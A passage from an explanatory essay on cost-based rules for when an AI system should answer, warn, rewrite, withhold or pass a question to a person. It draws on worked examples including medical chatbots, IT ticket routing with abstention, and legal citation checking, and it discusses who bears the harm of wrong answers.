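Members of the public are less able to check medical advice, and an error could do much more harm. With $L = 10$ and 30% of users checking perfectly, a warning is worth −2.8 per flagged answer. Rewriting is worth 0.06 before subtracting anything for the wait, or −0.8 if the detector misses half of the bad second drafts. Withholding the answer is the safest choice unless the operator has tested the detector on rewritten answers.

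But counting a refusal as zero may be wrong here. Someone who describes chest pain and reads "I can't answer that" might wait instead of calling an ambulance. If a refusal is worth $A$, the warning is better when $V_{\text{warn}} > A$. In this example, a refusal would have to do nearly three times as much harm as a good answer does good for the warning to be better.

The refusal would be more useful if the chatbot showed an emergency number or advice that a clinician wrote in advance, neither of which depends on the model. The chatbot also needs different thresholds for refusing on different topics, since a wrong clinic opening time usually does far less harm than a wrong dose.

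### An agent whose output nobody reads

Some systems act on a model's output directly, for example by placing an order or passing a result to another program. No person reads the warning in these cases, so $h$ is zero and the warning does nothing about the error. Another program can check for the warning and stop the action, but then the system is withholding the answer.

The harm $L$ also includes any harm done when later steps use the bad output. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold from the value of each outcome, which reduces to $L/(B+L)$ here. Its illustrative thresholds are a 90% chance of being right for an agent that trades shares and 50% for a paper summary in a student's literature review. These figures imply that a bad trade does nine times as much harm as a good trade does good, and that the harm and benefit are equal for a summary.

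Routing IT support tickets, which software does before any person reads them, is a modest example of when abstaining can be the better choice. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) assumed a penalty of 0 for a correct route, 1 for having a person sort the ticket and 5 for a wrong route. On 9,567 test tickets, a simple trained classifier sent 15.3% to the wrong department when it routed everything. When it passed its less certain cases to a person, only 3.5% of all tickets went to the wrong department, and the average penalty fell from 0.763 to 0.472. These averages imply that people would have sorted about 30% of the tickets. Of every 1,000 tickets, they would have sorted about 118 that the classifier would have misrouted and 179 that it would have routed correctly.

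With these costs, the software should route a ticket if its chance of being right is at least 80%. But Gupta found that a score threshold of 0.60 gave the lowest average cost on the calibration data, 0.461, compared with 0.537 at 0.80. The classifier evidently underestimated its own accuracy. An operator who took the threshold straight from the cost rule would have paid for much unnecessary sorting, so the scores need checking against labelled examples before the threshold is set.

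An operator can also reduce $L$ instead of raising the threshold. For example, an agent that booked seats in the archive's reading room could make provisional bookings that staff or visitors can cancel.

### Regenerate first, then what?

After rewriting, the archive has about 51 drafts that have failed twice, and it can handle those differently from the 170 flagged the first time. About 76% of the 51 are unsupported, compared with 47% of the 170. If nobody checks, showing these drafts with a warning is better than withholding them only while $L$ is below about 0.3. Rewriting and then showing the failures with a warning therefore makes sense only when errors are nearly harmless or readers check almost everything.

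A second rewrite is also less worthwhile than the first. If the success rates stayed the same, it would beat withholding up to an $L$ of about 6.6, compared with 11 for the first rewrite. In practice the limit would probably be lower, because rewrites fail more often on hard questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies this idea while a model is still writing, stopping it once the expected value of continuing falls below the value of the fallback. The number of retries should then depend on the harm and on how good the fallback is.

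If only part of a draft fails the check, the system can withhold the doubtful claim and keep the rest, unless the rest would mislead without it. The archive's visitor still gets the opening hours and the booking rule, which is more useful than no answer.

The remaining questions can go to a person. If staff always answer correctly, this is better than withholding an answer whenever their time costs less than the answer is worth. Gupta cites an industry average of $17.19 for a phone request to an IT service desk in North America. At that price, passing on all 170 flagged drafts would cost about $2.92 per question, averaged over all questions asked. Rewriting first and passing on only the 51 failures would cost about $0.88, plus the cost of rewriting. An archive's staff may cost less, but rewriting first would cut staff costs by the same proportion.

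A second model can help decide which answers a person should see. Demir gave models excerpts from American court opinions and asked which of five listed rulings the court was citing. In 31% of the items, Demir had removed the correct ruling from the list. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong ruling on 18.4% of the items. When the system accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, and otherwise sent the item to a person, wrong answers fell to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person received an item whose correct ruling was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

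By these figures, requiring agreement is better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person. This scoring leaves out reviews that were needed, so it understates the work for staff.

A system can also pass a question on before writing anything, but it has to pick the right questions. One of the small models that Yang and colleagues trained chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices to attempt a problem or pass it on were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. A different training method raised the figure to 87.8%.

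### Can anyone price the harm?

Choosing a value for $L$ is the weakest part of the method. As far as Demir knows, nobody has measured how the harm of a wrong citation compares with that of a needless review, even though courts publish the sanctions they impose. Gupta's figures are also assumptions. A wasted trip to the archive may take one visitor ten minutes and require another to use a day's leave, and an average hides that difference.

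An operator often doesn't need an exact value for $L$, since the choice of policy changes only when $L$ crosses a limit. Gupta repeated the ticket analysis with 16 combinations of costs, and in 14 of them passing some tickets to a person was better than passing all or none. An operator can also work backwards from a policy to the harm it assumes. If the archive shows flagged answers with a warning and 30% of visitors check them, it is acting as if a bad answer does less than 1.4 times as much harm as a good one does good. Staff may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate the harm directly.

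A more serious objection is that the people who gain from an answer may not be the ones it harms. The archive saves staff time when its assistant answers, but the visitor makes the wasted trip when the answer is wrong. A lawyer saves time with an AI draft, but a bad citation can harm the client and make work for the court. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can justify a policy that is bad for some of them.

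It also gives an operator a reason to prefer warnings. Suppose the archive gets the full benefit of a good answer but bears only a tenth of the harm from a bad one. If nobody checks, the archive will prefer warning to withholding until $L$ reaches about 11, although warnings leave visitors worse off on average once $L$ passes 1.1. When visitors do check, the effort of checking also falls on them.

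Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the policy, rather than the vendor. That brings the decision closer to the people affected, but the client and the court still have no say. An operator can protect them by setting a maximum rate of unsupported answers for each group of users or type of question, and using the cost rule only to choose among policies that meet that limit.
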